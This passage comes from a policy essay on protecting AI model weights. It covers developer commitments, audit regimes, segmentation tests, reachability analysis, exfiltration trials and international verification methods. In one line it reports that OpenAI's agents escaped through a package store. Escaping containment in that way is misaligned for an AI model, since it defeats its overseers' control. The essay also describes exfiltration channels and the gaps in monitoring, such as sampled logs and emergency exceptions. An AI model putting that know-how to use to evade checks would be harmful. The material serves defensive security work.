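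A contract can also be far more precise than a law. A developer renting a cluster could require a separate management key for each device, a BMC network that no tenant can reach, and the right to test both before moving in. Such terms would have caught several of the faults that Nanos and colleagues found at GPU rental companies, whereas requiring a certificate might not have. But contracts are usually private, and normally only the two parties can enforce them. If the developer accepts a weak network in return for faster delivery, nobody else has a say, even though a theft could harm other people.

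### What the developers promise

The developers' policies are hard to compare because each uses its own scale. One way to compare them is by what each would require if the company built a model that could automate much of its AI research, the case the SL5 Task Force worries about most.

The clearest guidance comes from Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends security around RAND's SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and around SL4 for one that could fully automate it. But Google presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, not as a promise to meet them if other companies don't.

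OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 doesn't use RAND's security levels. It requires security controls such as restricted access and several layers of defence for a model with "High" capability. OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reaches "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate controls. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements in some circumstances if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

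Anthropic's formal commitments have become weaker in some respects. In May 2025, shortly before it activated its ASL-3 protections, it changed its policy so that those protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Semafor reported that in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It still commits to maintain the ASL-3 protections, and its hardening work since April goes beyond what it had in 2025. Its security practice may therefore be improving even though its binding commitments have weakened, but outsiders can't verify that practice nearly as easily as they can check the commitments.

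The other developers' wording varies widely. Meta's February 2025 framework promised to protect its riskiest models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". xAI made a stronger claim in August 2025, writing that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated thief who didn't work for a state, but it didn't give enough detail for anyone to check this.

Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the twelve policies they graded in 2025, often where a company would have to do something expensive. Some policies had become weaker without a clear explanation. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments their competitors have already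 made.

California, New York and Illinois now require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can still weaken the framework if it explains why.

### Measures or results

Regulators could prescribe specific measures, such as a separate network for BMCs, or a result, such as keeping criminal groups from stealing the weights.

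Compliance is easier to check when rules require specific measures. For example, an inspector can test within minutes whether a research server can reach a baseboard management controller (BMC). Companies also know what to buy, and they can't claim that their own design is good enough until someone proves otherwise. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that developers currently either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for judging them. A common list of measures would at least provide that basis.

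A list of specific rules can be wrong for the site or go out of date. Requiring a firewall to inspect all traffic between servers makes sense in an office but would severely slow a training cluster. A rule written in early 2025 might have accepted any valid hardware attestation, and the TEE.fail attack later that year showed how to forge one. A company can also complete the list and stop looking for weaknesses it doesn't cover. Wiley, which advises companies affected by such rules, wants NIST to give those companies flexibility and not favour particular technologies.

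Rules that prescribe results avoid these problems, but the most important result, that no one steals the model weights, is almost impossible to observe. A company that has detected no theft may have excellent security or poor monitoring. If a rule requires only "adequate" security, a dispute over what that means may not arise until after the weights have been stolen.

Regulators could, however, require some narrower results that can be measured. For example, they could require that copying a complete model out of the network take at least a set number of days at the highest speed the hardware allows, or cap the number of machines and people that can reach unencrypted weights. Companies could meet such rules with data diodes or rate limits, and inspectors could test compliance without waiting for an attack. These rules seem a better basis for law than a long list of required products or a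 requirement for "adequate" security. Simple measures with few good alternatives, such as isolating baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and having a second person approve access to weights, could also be compulsory.

The EU Code comes closest to this mixture because it states an objective, lists measures and allows substitutes. This approach depends on the AI Office having engineers who can tell whether a substitute works as well as the listed measure.

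## Evidence that the isolation works

A company that meets all these requirements on paper still has to show that its network behaves as designed. This is easier to check if the company makes a specific claim, such as "no public inference server can reach the weight store except through the loading service", than if it says "our model weights are isolated", which doesn't specify the machines covered. The loading service is a program that checks an inference server's identity and sends it only the model that the server is allowed to run.

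The claim is false if any other route exists, over any network and through any number of machines. Even if the claim is true, every inference server already holds a copy of one model in memory, so the isolation protects only the rest of the store, such as unreleased models.

### The evidence file

A company can gather its evidence for the claim in a file of eight items. The last column lists the NIST SP 800-53 controls that each item supports most directly.

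| Evidence | What it proves | For how long | What it misses | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow table | Which connections the company means to allow | Until someone approves a new one | Whether the network follows the table | AC-4 |
| Configurations | Which rules the firewalls and switches have loaded | Until the next change | Faulty devices, and devices nobody listed | SC-7, SC-7(21) |
| Reachability analysis | Whether those rules allow another route | Until the next change | Differences between the calculation and the real network | AC-4, SC-7(21) |
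| Penetration test | Whether skilled attackers found another route | The days of the test | Routes they didn't try | CA-8 |
| Traffic logs | Which connections took place | The period the logs cover | Open routes that nobody has used | SC-7, CA-7 |
| Attestation records | That the servers started approved software | Until they restart | Flaws in the approved software | AC-4, indirectly |
| Change history | Who changed a rule and who approved it | Permanently, for recorded changes | Changes outside the approval system | CA-7 |
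| Exfiltration test | How much data a trial theft could take out | Until the defences or the traffic change | Methods the testers didn't try | SC-7(10) |

AC-4 requires a company to enforce its rules about where information may flow. SC-7 covers monitoring and controlling traffic at the network's boundaries, and SC-7(21) covers isolating particular components, in this case the weight store. SC-7(10) requires a company to prevent data theft and test whether its defences work. CA-7 covers continuous monitoring, and CA-8 covers penetration tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission.

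NIST leaves blanks in these controls for each company to fill in, including which components to isolate. Two companies can therefore satisfy the same control with very different evidence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* fills in some of the blanks, but version 0.1 has no controls from the CA family and leaves monitoring and penetration tests to existing government baselines.

Evidence of isolation should come from the devices themselves, because the configuration in a company's code repository shows only what engineers meant to install. An engineer who logs in to a switch during an emergency and opens a port may leave no trace in the change history. A nightly comparison of the approved settings with the running ones would reveal the open port.

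Traffic logs can miss small connections, because many switches record only a sample of packets. A switch that records one packet in 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing a ten-packet connection, which may be enough for an intruder to learn that the weight store is reachable. Stealing one terabyte takes about 244 million packets of 4,096 bytes, and the switch would record roughly 244,000 of them. Sampled logs are therefore good evidence that nobody has copied a whole model over the monitored cables, but poor evidence that the isolation would prevent it.

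The finished file is also a map of the network and its weak points, so the company has to guard it closely.

### How payment companies test segmentation

Many businesses that handle card payments separate the systems that hold card data from the rest of their network, so that fewer systems fall under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). These businesses have had to test whether the separation works for years.

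According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024), a system is out of scope only if it couldn't affect the security of card data even after an attacker had taken it over, and a penetration test confirms that it can't connect.

For the weight store, this means testers should start with full control of an inference server. They would look for the store on the ordinary network, on the accelerator network and through the server's BMC. They would also ask the loading service for models that the server is not allowed to run, and try to start a program under the loading service's identity.

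The same guidance covers possible connections as well as existing ones. If a cloud program runs only briefly when triggered, the payment rules still apply to it if its settings would let it connect to card data. An AI company could treat Kubernetes jobs the same way and count permission to start a job with access to the weight store as a route, even when no such job is running.

Every company that relies on segmentation must test it at least once every 12 months under PCI DSS requirement 11.4.5 (Chekuri, *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements*). Under requirement 11.4.6, service providers, which handle card data for other businesses, must test at least every six months and after any change to the segmentation (PCI Security Standards Council, *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*, 2025). The testers can be employees if they are qualified and independent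 of the people whose work they test.

Service providers once had to test their segmentation only yearly. Testing every six months became compulsory in February 2018, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement impact timing of penetration tests*. Providers with several customers on shared systems must also test the separation between those customers every six months, under a requirement reproduced in WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*. Companies must review the settings of their network controls just as often, according to Vanta's *What is the official requirement-by-requirement change log*.

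An AI company could adopt these intervals today, applying the six-month rule to clouds that rent accelerators to several developers. Testing after every change would be much harder, because a cloud that redraws its network partitions for 20 new jobs a day makes more than 3,600 changes in six months. No team could run a full penetration test after each one. The cloud provider could instead have people attack the software that makes the changes, and run a short automatic test after every change.

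### What 3,000 probes can show

Suppose the rules are meant to block every direct connection among the 1,024 servers in the earlier example, which have 1,047,552 possible paths between them. A tester picks 3,000 of these paths at random and tries to connect along each one, and every attempt fails.

If a fraction *p* of the paths were open, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The tester can therefore say only, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.1% of the paths are open. That still allows for roughly 1,050 open paths, any one of which may be enough for an intruder.

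Random probes find large mistakes. If one wrong rule lets a group of 64 servers connect to another group of 64, it opens 4,096 paths, and the chance that 3,000 probes miss them all is less than 1 in 100,000. But 3,000 probes have only about a 0.3% chance of finding a forgotten exception for a single pair of servers. Raising that chance to 95% would require testing 95% of all the paths.

A probe also tests only one port, and a server has 65,535 ports for TCP connections alone. Trying every port on every path would take almost 69 billion probes, or about 19 hours if each server sent 1,000 per second. That is feasible, but it would set off a lot of alarms and show only which ports were open that day.

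Testing a narrow claim takes far less work. If the company has 200 inference servers and the weight store has 10 addresses, there are 2,000 direct paths to try. At the same speed, the servers could test every port on every path in about 11 minutes. This exhaustive test should replace random sampling wherever the company knows which paths matter, but it doesn't cover routes through other machines.

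### Calculating every path

Reachability analysis uses device configurations to find the paths that traffic could take through a network, without sending any packets. Batfish, an open-source program, works this way, and Amazon offers a similar tool for networks in its cloud.

A basic firewall rule matches packets by their source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. In IPv4, these fields take up 104 bits, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. That is too many to test one by one, so the software groups together packets that every device handles in the same way. It then follows each group from device to device until the packets reach a destination or a rule drops them. An engineer can ask whether any packet from an inference server could reach the weight store directly. If one could, the software gives an example packet and its route, which helps the engineer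 find the faulty rule.

Finding routes with several steps takes a further calculation, which must assume that an intruder might control any machine along the way. Suppose the inference servers may send logs to a logging server, and the logging server may save old logs on the storage system that also holds the weights. The first calculation finds nothing wrong, because no packet can travel from an inference server to the storage system. But an intruder who takes over the logging server can open a new connection to the storage system. The further calculation would find this route, and the company could then move the old logs to separate storage.

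With this assumption, the analysis will usually find more routes than a company can remove, because almost every server communicates with some management service and the management servers can reach everything. The company then has to argue that an intruder would probably fail to take over the management servers, a claim it cannot settle by calculation.

The result also depends on an accurate model of the network. The software won't detect a cable in the wrong port, a device missing from the inventory or a fault in a switch's firmware. It may also count rules that aren't in force, such as Kubernetes policies on a cluster with no plugin to enforce them, and so report an open path as closed. A tool made for ordinary networks may not cover InfiniBand or NVLink.

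Permitted connections can be dangerous too. Before OpenAI's agents escaped through the package store in July, an analysis of the firewall rules would have shown only an approved connection to an approved server.

Random probes are more useful for checking the software's model of the network than for checking the paths themselves. A tester can randomly pick some paths that the software marks as open and some that it marks as closed, then try them all. Any mismatch means the model is wrong, and the same error will often affect many other paths.

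### A trial theft

In an exfiltration test, staff put a model-sized file of random data on an inference server and try to get it out of the network. They might upload it openly, send it through DNS lookups or hide it in the server's answers to customers. Using real weights would be an unnecessary risk because the attempt might succeed.

The test report should state how much data escaped as well as whether an alarm went off. If staff respond to an alarm and stop a transfer after 20 minutes, 150 gigabytes will already have left over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The most compressed trillion-weight model in the earlier table takes up 144 gigabytes, so the company would have lost the model despite detecting the theft.

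A hardware rate limit is easier to test than a detector. Testers send as much data as they can from all the servers behind the limiter at once and measure how much arrives on the other side. The result remains valid until someone replaces the device or adds another link. Testing for hidden channels depends far more on which channels the testers think to try, so a failure to find one is weaker evidence.

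### A network that keeps changing

Guo and Tomlinson criticise traditional audits for relying on "point-in-time snapshots", because companies update their AI models often and spread the data over many storage systems. They want automatic, real-time logging wherever a system handles data, and a record of each dataset from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights.

Their criticism applies well to the weight store. Each time a company releases a model, it adds files to the store, hashes to the list of approved software and permissions to the loading service. A customer can learn little from a January audit about permissions added in July.

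Emergencies are a bigger risk. If the loading service fails, an engineer may let the inference servers read from the store directly so that customers can keep using the model. This exception may stay in place because nobody remembers to remove it. If such an exception appears at a random time between two tests, it lasts for half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests and 12 hours with daily ones. A thief can copy a model in well under an hour, so even a daily test can come too late.

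Checking each change before it takes effect is safer. The company's software can calculate the paths under the proposed rules and reject the change if it would open a new route to the store. Emergency changes would have to go through the same check, so it must be fast and work when other systems have failed.

Real-time logging everywhere seems too ambitious for the accelerator network, where RDMA leaves few records. Guo and Tomlinson add that logging must not slow the computation, and acknowledge that the speed and complexity of these systems make monitoring very difficult. More logs also wouldn't reveal an unused route. Snapshots are enough for things that seldom change, such as the walls and the cables inside them.

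Guo and Tomlinson recommend "verification by design", which means building tests and monitoring into a data centre from the start. For the weight store, a company could place a test server in every zone to try forbidden connections at any time without disturbing customers.

### What an audit report establishes

For a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor might pick 25 firewall rule changes and ask to see the approval for each. If all 25 have one, up to about 11% of all the changes could still lack approval, at 95% confidence.

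The company describes its own controls in a SOC 2 report, so an auditor may confirm that the company "restricts access to production storage" even if nobody has tried to reach the weight store from an inference server. The report would be much more useful if the company stated that inference servers cannot reach the weight store and the auditor tested that claim.

An ISO 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. The auditor may look at how the company separates its networks, but the certificate covers risk management in general and doesn't establish that any particular network route is blocked.

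FedRAMP comes closest to the evidence file because its assessors test controls from SP 800-53 itself. Under its traditional process, a provider undergoes a yearly assessment, including a penetration test, and reports vulnerability scan results every month. The approval covers only the service the provider offers the government, so it may not cover the servers that process the public's queries.

A customer who cares about the weight store can't rely on the report's name. It makes sense to ask whether the store is in scope, where the penetration testers started and what has changed since.

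### Who should judge the evidence

The company knows its own network best and is the only party that can easily check it every day. But it also has the most to gain from passing. The security officer who approves protected rooms under the SL5 draft, for example, may be under pressure to open a site on time. Self-certification is more credible if the company makes precise claims, risks a penalty for false ones and can't delete the records of failed tests.

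An independent auditor has less reason to overlook a fault, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The yearly audit in Illinois doesn't require the auditor to have expertise in network security. Auditors can learn more if they choose what to test. They could arrive unannounced, name 20 inference servers and start the penetration test from those. They could also copy the configurations directly from the switches and run their own reachability analysis on the company's premises, so the network map never leaves the building.

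The payment industry also has enforcers with good reason to be strict. Banks and card companies, rather than the PCI Security Standards Council, enforce the council's standard, and card fraud costs them money. An AI company's customers lose little when someone steals its model weights, so they have less reason to insist on proof that its isolation works.

A government can use secret knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack, and it can refuse to approve a site. But it has few specialists, and its approval can go out of date as quickly as any other audit. A government that urgently wants to use a model may also accept gaps. If one agency collected the evidence files of every AI company, foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to attack it.

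Daily checks by the company and unannounced tests by independent specialists are probably enough to show that the isolation works against criminal groups. Neither the company nor a private auditor is likely to know what the most capable states can do, so it would be hard to show that the isolation works against them without government testers.

### Verification without seeing the secrets

A rival government wouldn't accept a certificate from the company's own government, and the company wouldn't let a rival's inspectors read its data. Researchers who study international AI agreements have looked for ways around this problem, mainly to verify what a data centre computes. Some of their methods could also provide evidence of isolation.

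Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to do this with network taps:

1. A splitter on an optical fibre copies all the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside.
2. A simple device, which nobody can reprogram, turns the copied traffic into hashes and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The owner receives the same hashes and can check that the device sent nothing else.
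3. The owner keeps the original traffic on site.
4. Later, the inspector picks parts of the record at random. The owner has to produce data that matches the hashes, so altered data would fail the check.
5. Each side provides a computer that it trusts. In an isolated environment on the site, the computers examine the data and repeat the model's calculations, then release a result only if they agree.

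Random sampling works better on records than with 3,000 probes, because the owner wants to avoid being caught even once. If one in every 1,000 parts of the record contains a violation, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector can also recheck the same records with better software.

Taps would be less useful for the claim about the weight store. Cankaya would put them on the external links, because the accelerator and storage networks carry much more data and are harder to tap. The taps would therefore miss an inference server that wrongly reads from the store, since that traffic stays on the internal networks. Taps could help show that the weights haven't left the building, but only if guards and inspections ensure that every outgoing cable has one.

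Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. His proposal is a working draft, which he published to invite corrections. One unsolved problem is how to tell cheating from an ordinary fault, since a single flipped bit can make a hash fail to match.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) suggests extending attestation from single chips to a whole data centre and giving outsiders access to tamper-evident cameras and verifiable entry records. If the switches could sign a statement of their loaded rules, an inspector could check part of the claim about the weight store directly. Aarne describes the existing technologies as a patchwork without common standards.

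None of this is ready for a dispute between hostile states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent methods: security features in chips, network taps, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could evade the first three until research has made substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

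Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, so inspectors could use them much sooner. A network engineer might know about an emergency exception that no log contains. Baker and colleagues caution that these methods depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues that most methods need years of work, but that physical inspections can often replace them. One of its more practical ideas is to give a group of, say, 128 accelerators fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's answers but not the gradients for a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code.

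A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to stop secret training across many sites, but it would also slow down anyone copying weights out. It may therefore be the first part of a company's isolation that outsiders can verify without learning the company's secrets.
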